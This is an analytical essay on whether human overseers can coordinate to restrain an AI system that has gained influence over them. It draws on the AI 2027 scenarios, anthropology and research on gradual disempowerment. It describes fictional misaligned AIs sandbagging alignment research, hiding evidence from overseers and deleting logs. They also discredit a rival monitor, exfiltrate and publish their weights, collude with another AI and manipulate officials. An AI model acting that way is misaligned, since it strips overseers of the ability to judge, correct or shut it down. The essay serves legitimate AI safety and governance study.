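# Coordinated human action to restrain an AI system that has gained influence over its operators

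## Several people in charge of one AI system they have come to trust

Several people, such as directors, executives, security staff or government officials, often share the authority to limit an AI system, and over time they may come to rely on its work and advice. If each of them separately begins to distrust it, anyone who moves against it alone may fail and suffer for trying. Each therefore has a reason to wait for the others, and while they wait the system may gain more influence over all of them. People who say that somebody can always switch off a dangerous AI are assuming that those who share the switch will agree to use it before it is too late.

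*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed fictional scenario from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research foundation; Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher. In the scenario, an invented American company called OpenBrain builds Agent-4 in September 2027. Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of it at about 50 times the speed of human thought. The company meant Agent-4 to follow a written specification of goals and rules, but the system is "misaligned", meaning that training gave it other drives instead. It wants to succeed at tasks, grow in influence and avoid shutdown, and it secretly plans to build its successor to serve those drives.

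Agent-3, the previous model, finds that Agent-4 does better at some research on alignment (the work of making AI systems keep to their makers' intentions) when random noise disturbs its workings, almost as if it had been putting effort into doing that research badly. Probes, tools that look for telltale patterns inside the network, keep flagging thoughts about deception and takeover, sometimes when the task gives no reason for them. Each finding could have an innocent explanation, and the probes are prone to false alarms. The safety team still circulates a memo asking OpenBrain to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. Leadership hesitates because a Chinese competitor, DeepCent, is only two months behind. By this time Agent-4 also controls much of the company's daily operation and handles its cybersecurity.

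In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The worried researchers tell the committee that the whole project now depends on a system that may be working against them. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give up the American lead. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

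### The two endings

Here the story forks, and the committee splits six to four in both branches.

In the "race" ending, six committee members vote to go on using Agent-4. OpenBrain amends the specification and retrains the model a little, which removes the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 is excellent at predicting which evidence would make the committee stop, and it keeps all of that evidence from them while quickly supplying polished evidence in its favor. The AI Futures Project adds that persuading the committee is not especially hard, since the members decided months earlier that things were probably fine and nothing bad has happened since. In the scenario, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have a plausible chance of controlling their own future. In 2030, a later system that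 Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart designed together kills almost everyone.

In the "slowdown" ending, six members vote to slow down and reassess. They first lock the shared memory through which Agent-4's copies had communicated, so the copies have to write to each other in English, which weaker models can read. Researchers then isolate older versions of Agent-4 and ask each the same questions. Unable to agree on a story, the copies contradict one another. These contradictions finally persuade the leadership to shut Agent-4 down, though Kokotajlo and colleagues note that far less would have persuaded most people. Agent-4 could speed up AI research by a factor of 70, but its first replacement manages only 20, so DeepCent draws level with the company for a while.

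Two members changing their minds would turn one vote into the other.

Readers of the scenario questioned why, in the slowdown ending, Agent-4 let the committee lock its memory. It ran the network's security, so it could presumably have read the discussions about its own misalignment. One author replied that Agent-4 might be very good at AI research but much worse at corporate politics, that the committee could have decided out of its sight and acted before it had time to react, and that trying to break out while the evidence was still coming in would have been extremely risky for it. The author added that the race ending already depicts what happens if Agent-4 talks its way out. A reader countered that locking the memory would take planning, coding and testing, which are hard to hide from the system that guards the network. Agent-4 also had quieter options than a breakout, such as planting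 a backdoor or leaking damaging stories about the committee members who favored caution. The author granted that these strategies were plausible, said that none of them had come up in the group's wargames, and called the objection the best the team had received so far. The objection does seem serious, because the slowdown ending needs an agent that is dangerous enough to restrain but stays passive while people prepare to restrain it.

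In the follow-up scenario *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2026, Agent-4 instead expects to be caught and lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. Before a government test, it deletes the most damning entries from its logs. During the test, it casts suspicion on the rival model examining it, so human experts find the results ambiguous. The President orders the shutdown anyway, reasoning that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned, but the stolen copy is already out of his reach.

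Five writers chose the events in *AI 2027*, including the six-to-four votes, so none of this is evidence about what people would do. Kokotajlo described it to Lawfare as a "scenario forecast", and the AI Futures Project calls it a best guess, informed by about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The writers wrote the race ending first because it seemed to them the most plausible continuation, and added the slowdown ending because they also wanted to depict a more hopeful one. The story does provide a case that is specific enough to argue about and includes all the parts of the problem.

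### What the words mean

The *overseers* are the people who share formal authority over an AI system and could restrain it together. Economists call them principals. In the story, they are the members of the Oversight Committee. The safety researchers are not overseers, because they can warn and argue but cannot give orders. The *agent* is whoever the overseers have delegated work to, which can be a human subordinate, such as a minister or a general, or an AI system.

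*Influence* is the agent's power to shape what its overseers believe, want or can do without serious loss, whatever its formal authority. In the AI Futures Project's story, for example, Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions in mid-2028, but the authorities almost always accept its recommendations. The project holds that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist, so influence of this kind does not require superhuman charm.

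*Restraint* is any step that reduces what the agent can do, including cutting its access and pausing, retraining or replacing it. Locking the shared memory and the shutdown that followed were both examples. A *coalition* is enough overseers acting together for restraint to succeed.

*Dependence* is the loss the overseers would suffer if the agent stopped working for them. In October 2027, OpenBrain would mostly lose speed relative to a competitor. Two months later the loss would be personal, because senior officials talk to Agent-5 for hours every day. Losing it would feel to them like working without a laptop "plus being abandoned by your best friend".

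*Entrenchment*, written θ in formal models, is the share of overseers who must act together to restrain the AI system. If a committee of ten decides by simple majority, it needs six votes, so θ is 0.6. Entrenchment can rise even if the voting rule stays the same, because the rule only determines who may give the order. Carrying out the order may come to require the cooperation of more and more people, some of whom the system has won over. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the humans could probably still "pull the plug" in December 2027 if they tried. By the middle of 2028, Agent-5 has subverted the whole monitoring system, and it is doubtful that even a unanimous vote would be enough.

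Dependence makes overseers less willing to restrain an agent, and entrenchment makes it harder for willing overseers to succeed. The two are easy to confuse, but either could be high while the other is low.

### Three reasons for not acting

Overseers may fail to act because they do not know whether the agent is dangerous. This is the main problem on the Oversight Committee, where both sides have heard the same briefing but disagree about what it proves.

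They may also fail to act because they do not know whether the others will. An overseer can be quite sure that the agent is dangerous and still do nothing, if a failed attempt would lose her her job, her access or her standing with the agent's admirers. This is a *coordination problem*, in which each person wants to act only if enough others do. It has two stable outcomes: the same people, with the same opinions of the agent, may all act or all keep silent, depending on what they expect of each other. The chief executive's show of neutrality does harm here because it hides from the other members how one of the most important people would vote.

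Or the overseers may hope that somebody else will restrain the system. Restraint protects all of them, including those who took no part, while whoever leads the effort has to collect the evidence, quarrel with colleagues and take the blame if DeepCent pulls ahead. *Free riding* means leaving others to take on the work and the risk of an action whose benefit one will share.

Coordination problems and free riding look alike from outside, because in both of them people who would welcome restraint do nothing. To tell them apart, suppose that restraint takes six overseers out of ten, and one of them is told, truthfully, that the other nine are about to act. She will join if she was facing a coordination problem, because only the fear of acting alone held her back. If she was free riding, she will still do nothing, because nine are enough without her. (Had she heard that exactly five others would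 act, she might join in either case, since success would depend on her.) A remedy for one problem may therefore worsen the other. Assurance that others will act solves a coordination problem but gives a free rider another reason not to act. Getting a free rider to act takes a duty, a reward or a penalty.

A formal vote reduces both difficulties. No member of the Oversight Committee has to move first, and voting with the losing side presumably has milder consequences for a member than a failed attempt to cut off the servers. The fictional overseers are lucky to have a meeting where they can vote, which they got only because a whistleblower went to a newspaper. Overseers without a meeting must first find out whether anyone else would want one.

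### One switch, or several companies

Whether a single operator will press an off switch is a narrower question. The operator has to judge whether the agent is dangerous, and the switch has to work, but the operator doesn't have to wait for anyone else and can't leave the job to them. The President in the follow-up scenario comes close to this position. His experts disagree and the stakes are enormous, but one order from him is enough to shut Agent-4 down at OpenBrain.

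Rival companies that agree to slow down face a different problem from overseers of a single AI system. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports a proposal of this kind from the AI Futures Project, which wants to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to 2040 by slowing research, forcing more transparency from the laboratories and spreading power across more companies and countries. Each company in such an agreement can stop its own work at any time, but it fears that the others will carry on. None of the overseers of a single system can stop it alone, but once a coalition of them succeeds, the system is restrained for all of them.

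Rival firms and the overseers of a single AI system can face similar coordination problems, so evidence about rivals is of some use in understanding overseers. In *Import AI 468*, an issue of his AI newsletter, Clark (2026) summarizes a paper that models rival firms deciding whether to stop or to race. When trust between the firms is low, every equilibrium (a pattern of behavior that no firm gains by abandoning on its own) is certain to end in disaster. When trust is intermediate, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria, and the overseers' problem has this same structure. The rivalry also affects the committee's decision directly, because OpenBrain risks losing its two-month lead over DeepCent if it holds back.

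### Where opinions divide

One view is that people in this position will act together in time, because they keep the formal authority, share the danger, and tend to see signs of trouble accumulate until enough of them are convinced. A second view is that they will act too late, because the agent's influence and their dependence on it grow faster than their willingness to act. A third view is that the outcome depends mostly on what the overseers arranged beforehand, above all whether they set a *trigger*, a condition under which restraint follows without a new decision. *AI 2027* contains a small example of incomplete preparation. In August 2027, officials and OpenBrain agree to have an emergency shutdown system for any datacenter where somebody detects something suspicious. When suspicious findings emerge in September, the safety team has to argue its case in meetings.

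Five questions divide these views:

1. How do people who each distrust the agent find out that the others distrust it too? Acting in time is much easier if they can do so cheaply, and without the agent's learning of it first.
2. What do overseers gain and lose by waiting? Delay can bring better evidence, as the interrogation of the isolated copies did, and it can also raise entrenchment.
3. How far does the agent's influence weaken the will to restrain it? Overseers who no longer want to act will not be helped by learning one another's opinions.
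4. What did rulers and colleagues do in the past about subordinates who had grown powerful? Human history offers many such cases, though the subordinates in them could not copy themselves or think at 50 times normal speed.
5. How quickly did people restrain AI systems in 2025 and 2026? Quick action in those years favors the optimistic view only to the extent that the systems had already gained some influence over the people who acted.

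## The view that people will act together in time

On the optimistic view, an AI system that threatens its overseers gives them all the same reason to restrain it, whatever else they disagree about. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks argues that competition will favor selfish AI systems. But he ends the paper by saying that an outside danger can make individuals put their differences aside, and he urges companies and countries to treat AI as such a danger. People do sometimes react this way. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm wrote in *Conflict and the Evolution of Social Control* (2000) that members of a hunting band may join forces immediately when each feels directly threatened, and may also suppress behavior that has not yet hurt them but could later.

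Hendrycks himself raises the main objection, which is that people can fail to coordinate even when they all want the same outcome. Nobody wants a nuclear war, yet the United States and the Soviet Union kept their weapons on hair-trigger alert during the Cold War. He also describes a seminar that people would like to attend if enough others come. A few absences lead others to stay away, then more, until the seminar ends although everyone wanted it to go well. Overseers who would each join a coalition if it were large enough face the same difficulty. A fishing fleet fails for a different reason, free riding. Every fisher may know that the stock is collapsing, but one boat's restraint would hardly help, so each keeps fishing.

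A shared interest gives overseers a reason to want restraint, but to act together in time they also have to agree that the threat exists. The members of the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* all had an interest in surviving and still disagreed about the evidence.

### How hunting bands controlled their strongest members

Boehm's work suggests that people have often overcome these difficulties by forming what he calls a *reverse dominance hierarchy*. In an ordinary dominance hierarchy, such as that of a chimpanzee group, one or a few strong individuals control a submissive majority. In a reverse one, the majority unites and controls the strong individuals (*Hierarchy in the Forest*, 1999). Boehm thinks humans are naturally inclined to dominate each other and resent being dominated, so a band stays equal only as long as its members keep working at it. He believes that people lived like this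 for thousands of generations before chiefs and kings appeared.

One of Boehm's examples comes from Jean Briggs, an anthropologist who lived in the 1960s with the Utku, an Inuit group of fewer than three dozen people in northern Canada. A forceful man called Inuttiaq led their church services and began telling the congregation when to stand. They obeyed at first, but more and more of them ignored him until most did, and he stopped giving the order. Standing up in church had harmed nobody, and Boehm thinks the band was concerned about where such boldness might lead. People also feared Inuttiaq, because they thought a man who never lost his temper might kill if he ever did, but their fear did not preserve his authority once they acted together.

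The optimistic view depends on cases like this. The band acted early, without a leader or a meeting. It probably helped that everybody could see who had stayed seated, and that people gave up so little by doing so.

Bands could also respond more harshly, by shunning, expelling or killing a person. In a 1993 article excerpted in the P2P Foundation's *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, Boehm reports that !Kung communities in the Kalahari might execute extremely aggressive men, and that a Yaruro chief in South America was killed for making his own deals with outsiders. He notes that an entire community can readily kill a man who has no bodyguards or loyal police.

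A group that acts on early signs will sometimes act against the wrong party, as the Utku did with Briggs. Visiting sportsmen had ruined one of the band's two canoes and wanted to borrow the other, and she angrily told them what the canoes meant to the Utku. The Utku, who already found her temper alarming, kept her at a distance for three months. They relented after somebody explained that she had been angry on their behalf. Such mistakes are tolerable if the measure is mild and easy to reverse.

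This may not fully carry over to the overseers of an AI system, because Boehm's bands relied on knowing what everyone was doing. Their members gossiped constantly and tracked each other's conduct, but they still controlled adultery badly because the two people involved took care to hide it. An AI system that conceals its aims would be the kind of offender that bands failed to catch. Hendrycks makes a related point from Boehm's later work, which is that people with predatory inclinations mostly do not dare to act on them, so punishment teaches them caution but leaves the inclinations in place. A capable AI system could likewise behave well until it was strong enough to stop doing so.

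Later history is also discouraging. By Boehm's own account, the general trend for more than 5,000 years has been back toward hierarchy, with the democracies of recent centuries as a partial exception. He attributes the return of strong leaders partly to innate dispositions and partly to the obvious benefits that a good leader brings to everyone in a large group. An AI system that its overseers depend on is more like that kind of leader than like a bully. The people around it may stop being vigilant because they are better off that way, at least for a while.

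Data on egalitarian behavior are scarce, so Boehm did not draw a careful sample of societies. He used any source that described people sanctioning those who tried to dominate them, though he also looked for small societies in which one person did rule. His survey therefore shows that such coalitions occurred in many places, but not how often people tried to form one and failed.

### AI systems as members of the coalition

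Hendrycks applies the reverse dominance hierarchy to AI, but with AI systems doing most of the restraining. Many systems with different goals, assisted by people, would band together against any single system that tries to seize too much power. He calls this coalition an "AI Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's term for a collective with a monopoly on legitimate force. He thinks it may be the best protection against a malicious system that already exists, because laws matter little when nobody can enforce them.

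He acknowledges that a coalition could fail. It works only while no agent is stronger than all the others combined, and power tends to concentrate. His example is that eight billionaires own as much as the poorer half of the world. Weapons let weak people defeat a strong one, but a robust AI system may have few weaknesses to attack. The coalition's AI members might also collude against the humans.

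His proposal therefore gives human overseers only indirect support. If they need AI allies to match the agent, they must first decide which AIs to trust, and the agent can interfere with that decision, as Agent-4 does with the rival model in the AI Futures Project's follow-up scenario.

### Whether large societies would resist

Boehm's best cases come from bands in which everyone knew everyone. *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique published in August 2026 by Petr Jedlička of the Institute of Philosophy at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes an argument about whole societies. Jedlička considers scenarios in which people gradually lose control to AI, and objects that they lack a proper explanation of why people would let it happen. He concentrates on two papers from 2025. In Atoosa Kasirzadeh's scenario, comparatively modest harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic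 disruption accumulate until society collapses. In the scenario by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government, and institutions slowly stop serving people. Jedlička also criticizes Krook's account, in which people hand over their decisions to AI without challenging it, and Ishizaki and Sugiyama's model of self-improving AI, which assumes no outside disruption except limited resources.

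Jedlička begins by pointing out that the many feedback loops in the two main scenarios all make the danger worse. He thinks this is unrealistic because people notice and interpret what is happening to them, and they act on their interpretation whether or not it is accurate. For example, customers who expect a bank to fail will withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. Resistance to AI could therefore begin well before the measurable harm is large.

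Jedlička then turns from opinion to organized action. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm laborers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded protection against the use of AI. Jedlička points out that many of the workers whom AI threatens are highly skilled and may be better able to organize than earlier workers were. He also cites reactance, a psychological mechanism in which people who feel they are losing a freedom become determined to get it back. He doubts that the whole world would slide into the same condition together, because the European Union regulates more strictly than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls companies and public debate.

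From these steps he concludes that AI's future will branch, with reversals and open conflict on some branches. He uses *social singularity* to mean the point at which people's expectation of a technological breakthrough provokes a reaction strong enough to change how AI is developed or used. This could happen before the breakthrough itself, so a forecast that AI will take over might help prevent the takeover.

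Jedlička is right that a scenario should say what happens when people object. But he overstates how completely the work he criticizes ignores this, since he himself reports that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-enhanced security forces to hold off a revolution, an explanation some may find unconvincing. His history also supports a weaker claim than the optimistic view requires. The Luddites fought back, but he concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. A failed revolt may even strengthen the order it attacks. He expects some people to become attached to AI systems or to earn their living from them, and to defend them against everyone else. He also warns of survivorship bias, since the societies that escaped earlier technological traps are the ones still here to draw comforting lessons.

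Timing is a larger difficulty. Jedlička estimates that the mechanisms may take years or decades, and events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest erupted. The fictional committee in *AI 2027* has from October to December 2027. Jedlička's critique does not target such fast scenarios, and he suggests that *AI 2027* may be closer to reality because it includes a contest between the United States and China.

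The people who resist in his examples are also mostly workers and citizens, who cannot order anyone to cut off an AI system. They can make it harder for the overseers to do nothing, as the whistleblower does in *AI 2027*, but the overseers still have to decide whether to cut the system off.

### Authority over the machines

Overseers who do decide to act have legal authority over an AI system and control of its hardware, at least at first. They decide whether to deploy it, and they can deny it electricity, data and permission to operate. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland, who compares technology to an open door. An invention makes something possible, and people choose whether to do it.

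This advantage can shrink even if no law changes. In a story he calls speculative, Hendrycks imagines AI systems persuading their overseers that an accessible off switch is a needless liability. Other systems become part of power grids, finance and users' private lives, which makes them harder to deactivate. Governments might even grant AI systems a right to stay switched on. The men whom Boehm's bands killed had no bodyguards, but a bank that could not operate without an AI system would have its own reasons to oppose a shutdown, which would give the system similar protection. Legal authority therefore becomes less useful the longer overseers wait to use it, as entrenchment and dependence grow.

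### The number of people an adviser must persuade

An agent can also keep its overseers from using their authority by winning over enough of them. A commenter on Rushing's *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* (2026) doubts that this would be easy, and compares AI systems with human technical advisers, who often exaggerate the threats in their own field or bring political biases to their work. Politicians trust some advisers too much and others too little, but democracies have survived these mistakes. The commenter also expects developers to control what their systems say on the most serious questions, such as whether the systems are misaligned.

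Cody Rushing, who has run tabletop exercises that the *AI 2027* team created, gave two reasons why human advisers have done so little damage. The advisers struggled to influence many decision makers at once, and the decision makers still did nearly all the thinking about whether to believe them.

A calculation shows how much the first reason could matter. Suppose restraint takes six overseers out of ten, so the agent must win over five to block it. If the agent has a one in five chance with each overseer and they decide independently, it succeeds only about 3 percent of the time. If all ten rely on the same briefing and accept or reject it together, the agent succeeds 20 percent of the time. But if the agent is so entrenched that restraint takes nine of the ten, it needs to win over only two, and its chance of success rises to 62 percent even with independent overseers. Having many decision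 makers therefore makes restraint more likely when a modest coalition is enough, but less likely when nearly everyone must agree.

Rushing thinks that AI would remove the independence as well. In the essay's main example, an AI system tries to make a busy politician distrust a loyal adviser. The politician hears the accusation from the system, then finds support for it in a think-tank report, in emails from voters and in a remark by the chief of staff. The same AI has shaped all of these seemingly separate sources. The system has also been right about so many surprising things that one more does not stand out. Officials are already bringing AI into their work. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the chatbot Grok would join Google's AI inside the Pentagon's network.

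A competing AI system might expose the lie, which Rushing counts as a reason for hope. This can happen only if the systems do not collude and the rival can reach the politician. Officials who respond by distrusting all AI advice may also be at a disadvantage to colleagues who keep using it.

The disagreement narrowed when the two compared the systems they had in mind. Rushing was writing about AI that outperforms people at every remote job and speeds up AI research a hundredfold. The commenter usually thinks about somewhat weaker systems, around the level of Agent-3 and Agent-4, but agreed that people would probably be strongly tempted to defer to the stronger ones on every question of strategy. The commenter would attribute this to the systems' competence rather than to persuasion. The difference hardly matters for the overseers, who in either case would have stopped judging the advice for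 themselves.

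## The view that people will act too late

People who hold this view make one of two predictions. Some expect that overseers who depend on an AI system will never form a coalition against it. They argue mostly from economics and the study of institutions, and their argument applies even if the system is not hostile. Others expect a coalition to form only after the system is too entrenched to restrain. They usually have in mind a system that resists.

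### A coalition that never forms

The fullest case for the gloomier prediction is the one that Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues made in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). It concerns AI in general and its effect on whole societies, and it consists of six claims:

1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. They do so for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and they cannot function without human work and thought. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.
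3. As AI takes over the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Some of these systems already reward things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect each other, so trouble in one spreads to the rest.
6. If they all drift far enough, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence events, and may eventually be unable to feed themselves.

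The argument depends mostly on the third claim. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and labor's share of national output has stayed near 60 percent for more than a century. Businesses make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because somebody needs their work. If AI did the work, businesses would lose this reason to make what most people want unless governments redistributed income on an unprecedented scale.

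Governments need their citizens too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues point to countries funded by oil revenue, whose rulers have less need to listen to their citizens. A government funded by taxes from AI companies, with an automated police force, might be in the same position. Politicians would still pass the laws, but they might ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law was.

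People have usually needed time to learn to resist new kinds of manipulation, as they did with spam and online propaganda, and AI could invent new kinds faster than people learn. Until now, a destructive ideology has also needed enough living followers to keep it going, but it would not need them if AI systems spread it among themselves.

These changes reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades, and friendlier laws and attitudes then bring them more profit. Remedies can also move the problem somewhere else. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs to AI, they are less poor, but they depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. If they ask that government to protect their culture from AI, they give it power over what they read and hear.

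Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice that they were losing influence to AI and coordinate to stop it. They answer "not necessarily", because whichever institution people use to protect the others is itself under pressure. That is a reason coordination might fail. Their description of the early stages also suggests why people might not notice the problem, since those stages could look like success. The economy could grow, crime could fall and public services could improve while people made fewer and fewer of the decisions. Many people may be richer than before, which would leave them with little to organize against.

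### Dependence on a single system

*The Veto Variable* (2026) connects the case of a society worried about AI in general with that of an oversight committee worried about one agent. It argues that people could keep their authority but lose their influence even without many AI systems competing. A single agent could cause this by following its own best strategy, even if it had no harmful final goal and had to look after people's welfare, because the power to overrule it is a disadvantage to the agent whatever it is trying to do. The paper recalls Alexis de Tocqueville's fear of a mild and provident government that would keep its citizens in "perpetual childhood".

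*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal on AI and national security, describes how such dependence could reinforce itself. AI starts by writing emails and handling paperwork. Work speeds up, so people need more AI to keep pace, and in time AI supervises whole departments and supply chains. Anyone who insists on closer human oversight falls behind competitors who don't. Eventually people lose the skills they would need to take charge again. Switching the system off becomes like switching off the power grid, which is possible but ruinous. Armed forces would face the same problem, since an army that gave up its AI could not match one that had kept it.

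Each step in this account is a small decision that saves time or money, and overseers who look at any one step will usually find it sensible. Suppose a committee hands over one task a month for two years. Taking back the latest task would be easy but achieve little, and the committee never has to decide whether to take back all twenty-four, which would achieve a great deal. The fictional committee in *AI 2027* was better off because a leaked memo forced it to decide about Agent-4 as a whole.

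Handing decisions to an AI can also make people worse at judging them. According to *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), institutions lose some of their capacity for judgment each time a decision bypasses people. People can still vote, but they eventually lack the expertise and social standing to contest the AI's decisions.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that formal authority is not enough where safety relies on people stepping in. Those people also need enough information to recognize a problem, enough time to respond and a workable way to stop the activity. A director who approves a decision she cannot evaluate has the authority but lacks the information. A company may have the legal right to shut a system down, and the keys to the server room, but no other way to keep an essential service going.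 Sienicki and Sienicki do not count dependence as permanent disempowerment unless people have also lost every realistic way to regain control. They think independent backup systems and staff who still know how to do the work could preserve that possibility.

### Replacing one system with another

Zvi Mowshowitz, a critic of the economist Tyler Cowen, writes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that Cowen objected to the argument about whole societies by saying that people will own the AI systems and will therefore control them. Mowshowitz replies that many owners will choose to let their systems run on their own, because owners who insist on directing them will lose to those who don't. He also thinks stopping people from using AI would be much harder than stopping companies from developing it, because nations, firms and individuals would all have to give up better ways of doing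 things.

His reply works well against Cowen but less well against overseers who want to restrain one particular system. He leaves out resistance, which is Jedlička's complaint about gradual scenarios in general, and he overlooks that these overseers don't have to give up AI. A company that stopped using AI altogether might lose to its competitors, but one that replaced a suspect model with another might lose very little. Competition may even help it switch, because rival developers will be eager to sell it a replacement.

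Someone who expects no coalition can reply that the replacement may be much worse, as it was when OpenBrain replaced Agent-4. Overseers who cannot judge their current system will also struggle to judge the next one, so they may come to depend on a different system without regaining any influence. This seems right about dependence on AI in general. But a committee that regularly replaced its agent would at least make it harder for any one agent to become entrenched, provided the outgoing agent had not designed its successor.

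People other than the overseers could also act. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival states to threaten or carry out sabotage against an AI project that seems likely to dominate them or slip out of control, and a rival does not depend on the system it attacks. Such sabotage would restrain the system without a coalition, but it would be far more dangerous than coordinated action.

The prediction would look wrong if slowly accumulating evidence led overseers to restrict a system they relied on heavily, despite serious disadvantages to themselves. Restraint after a spectacular accident would be weaker evidence against it, because an accident gives people a clear occasion to act and gradual change does not.

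Kulveit and colleagues also suggest measuring the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the amount of money AI spends without supervision. If these fell while AI kept improving, that would count against their view. Overseers may accept nearly all of a system's advice because it is good, so how often they accept it is less informative. It would be more useful to know whether the organization carries out their decision when they reject the advice.

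### A coalition that comes too late

In the AI Futures Project's 2026 follow-up to *AI 2027*, a coalition forms quickly, and the President orders Agent-4's shutdown within about a month of the researchers' memo. But Agent-4 has seen the same evidence accumulate, and by then it has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. The evidence that could unite the overseers thus also gives the agent a reason to escape.

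In China, DeepCent's own misaligned model, Deep-1, sides with Agent-4 and steers experts into doubting the American test results. Agent-4's developer still decides to freeze it as a precaution, but Agent-4 sends copies of itself to cryptocurrency farms and regional cloud services around the world before the freeze is complete. In November it publishes its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that any government with enough computing power can run it. It then writes to political leaders in several dozen countries, telling them that America shut it down for refusing to be a tool of American dominance and that they can turn it off whenever they like.

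Washington threatens to punish any government that hosts Agent-4. It also offers other countries a share of its computing power and access to Elara-3, a safer model from a rival company, if they let American inspectors into their large datacenters. Many accept. More than a dozen, including India, Brazil and Russia, refuse and cautiously start giving Agent-4 minor tasks. Meanwhile, Agent-4 helps hackers, terrorists and criminal gangs, because it expects desperate governments to give it more power. By the end of November, many countries have put it in charge of aiming drone swarms and cruise missiles.

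Before the theft, restraining the system required only the President, but two months later, in late November, it requires every government that hosts the system. These governments also have more to lose by giving it up, because only the United States and China have a comparable AI.

Humanity survives in the story. In December an Iranian drone swarm hits an American company's datacenter in the United Arab Emirates, and the AI systems negotiate a settlement. Elara-3 keeps the Earth and a quarter of space's resources for the United States and its allies, and the two misaligned systems take the rest. Other governments sign the accompanying arms control treaty without learning about the division.

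### Which steps are assumptions

The scenario assumes that Agent-4 resists, so it is not evidence that an AI system facing restraint would do so. Its author wanted to explore what would happen in that case if several American companies were also close together in the race. The author also made AI more persuasive than in *AI 2027*, alignment slightly easier and the American government somewhat more competent.

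Several later steps could have gone differently:

- Agent-4 foresees that its overseers may catch it.
- A theft comes along at the right moment, and nobody notices the help from inside.
- Deep-1 cooperates with Agent-4 instead of exposing it.
- Copies leave DeepCent before the freeze.
- Enough governments agree to host Agent-4.

If each of the five steps had an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones had happened, all five would happen only about a third of the time. This figure understates the risk, because an agent whose first plan fails may have another, and the overseers have to stop every one. Nobody can reliably recall a model's weights once they are on public file-sharing networks, and this part of the story needs hardly any assumption.

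The author also chose the peaceful ending, largely because it was easier to work out, and found it plausible that the treaty would instead collapse into a world war.

### What late restraint can still do

Late restraint may still be quite valuable. Sienicki and Sienicki call an off switch a practical and effective safeguard in many settings, particularly when a model runs on known hardware. In the scenario, Agent-4 treats escaping alone as a last resort, because it would have little computing power, no alibi if caught and no powerful friends. Even with a dozen governments using Agent-4, the two misaligned systems put their chance of taking over at only 10 percent. They also expect to fall behind as the United States uses its much greater computing power to improve Elara-3, which is partly why they settle. The shutdown comes too late to get rid of Agent-4, but deprives it of the computing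 power it would have needed to win.

A pessimist can reply that most overseers will have no trustworthy Elara-3 in reserve. Shutting down one copy may also leave others running, and it does not undo what people and other software have already done with the system's output. Mowshowitz adds that people could pass a point of no return long before they saw the damage. He quotes a researcher known as davidad, who guessed that human extinction was 10 to 20 years away but that an irrecoverable loss of control might be one to five years away. If that is roughly right, overseers who wait for visible disaster will act years too late.

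If the point of no return is invisible, nobody can show that it still lies ahead. Mowshowitz thinks it is possible that people passed it when r1, a Chinese model that anyone could download, was released. Since any amount of good news is compatible with the prediction that people will act too late, the prediction needs a test that people can apply before the outcome is known.

One test of the prediction that people will act too late is whether overseers can cut off a capable system that already has wide access and has tried to protect itself, with investigators finding no surviving copies afterward. A single success would show only that late restraint is possible, but several would make the prediction hard to defend.

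Overseers could also learn from a yearly drill in which they switched off an important system at short notice and counted how many people had to cooperate. If the number stayed the same while the system took on more work, entrenchment would not be rising, contrary to this view. The drill would be less informative if the system recognized it as a drill, because the system could then cooperate every year and resist only a real shutdown.

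## The view that preparation decides the outcome

On the third view, whether overseers will restrain an agent in time depends largely on decisions made beforehand, such as who gives the order and who carries it out. A committee that can switch off an important system in a yearly drill has already settled both. The best time to make these decisions is before anyone distrusts the agent, when nobody has to accuse anybody and the agent has had little chance to win allies.

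People who hold this view can accept much of what the pessimists say. Overseers may hesitate, wait for each other and make excuses for a system they rely on, but they can arrange beforehand for it to stop while they hesitate and to restart only with their agreement.

### Choosing the agent

The earliest of these decisions is whom to appoint. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modeled this choice in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), for a ruler who needs a vizier, or chief minister. In the model, an enemy of the ruler may try to win the vizier over. The vizier gains if the plot succeeds and suffers badly if it fails, so he has to judge the enemy's strength. An able vizier does this well, which makes him more useful to the ruler but also better at recognizing when treason would benefit him.

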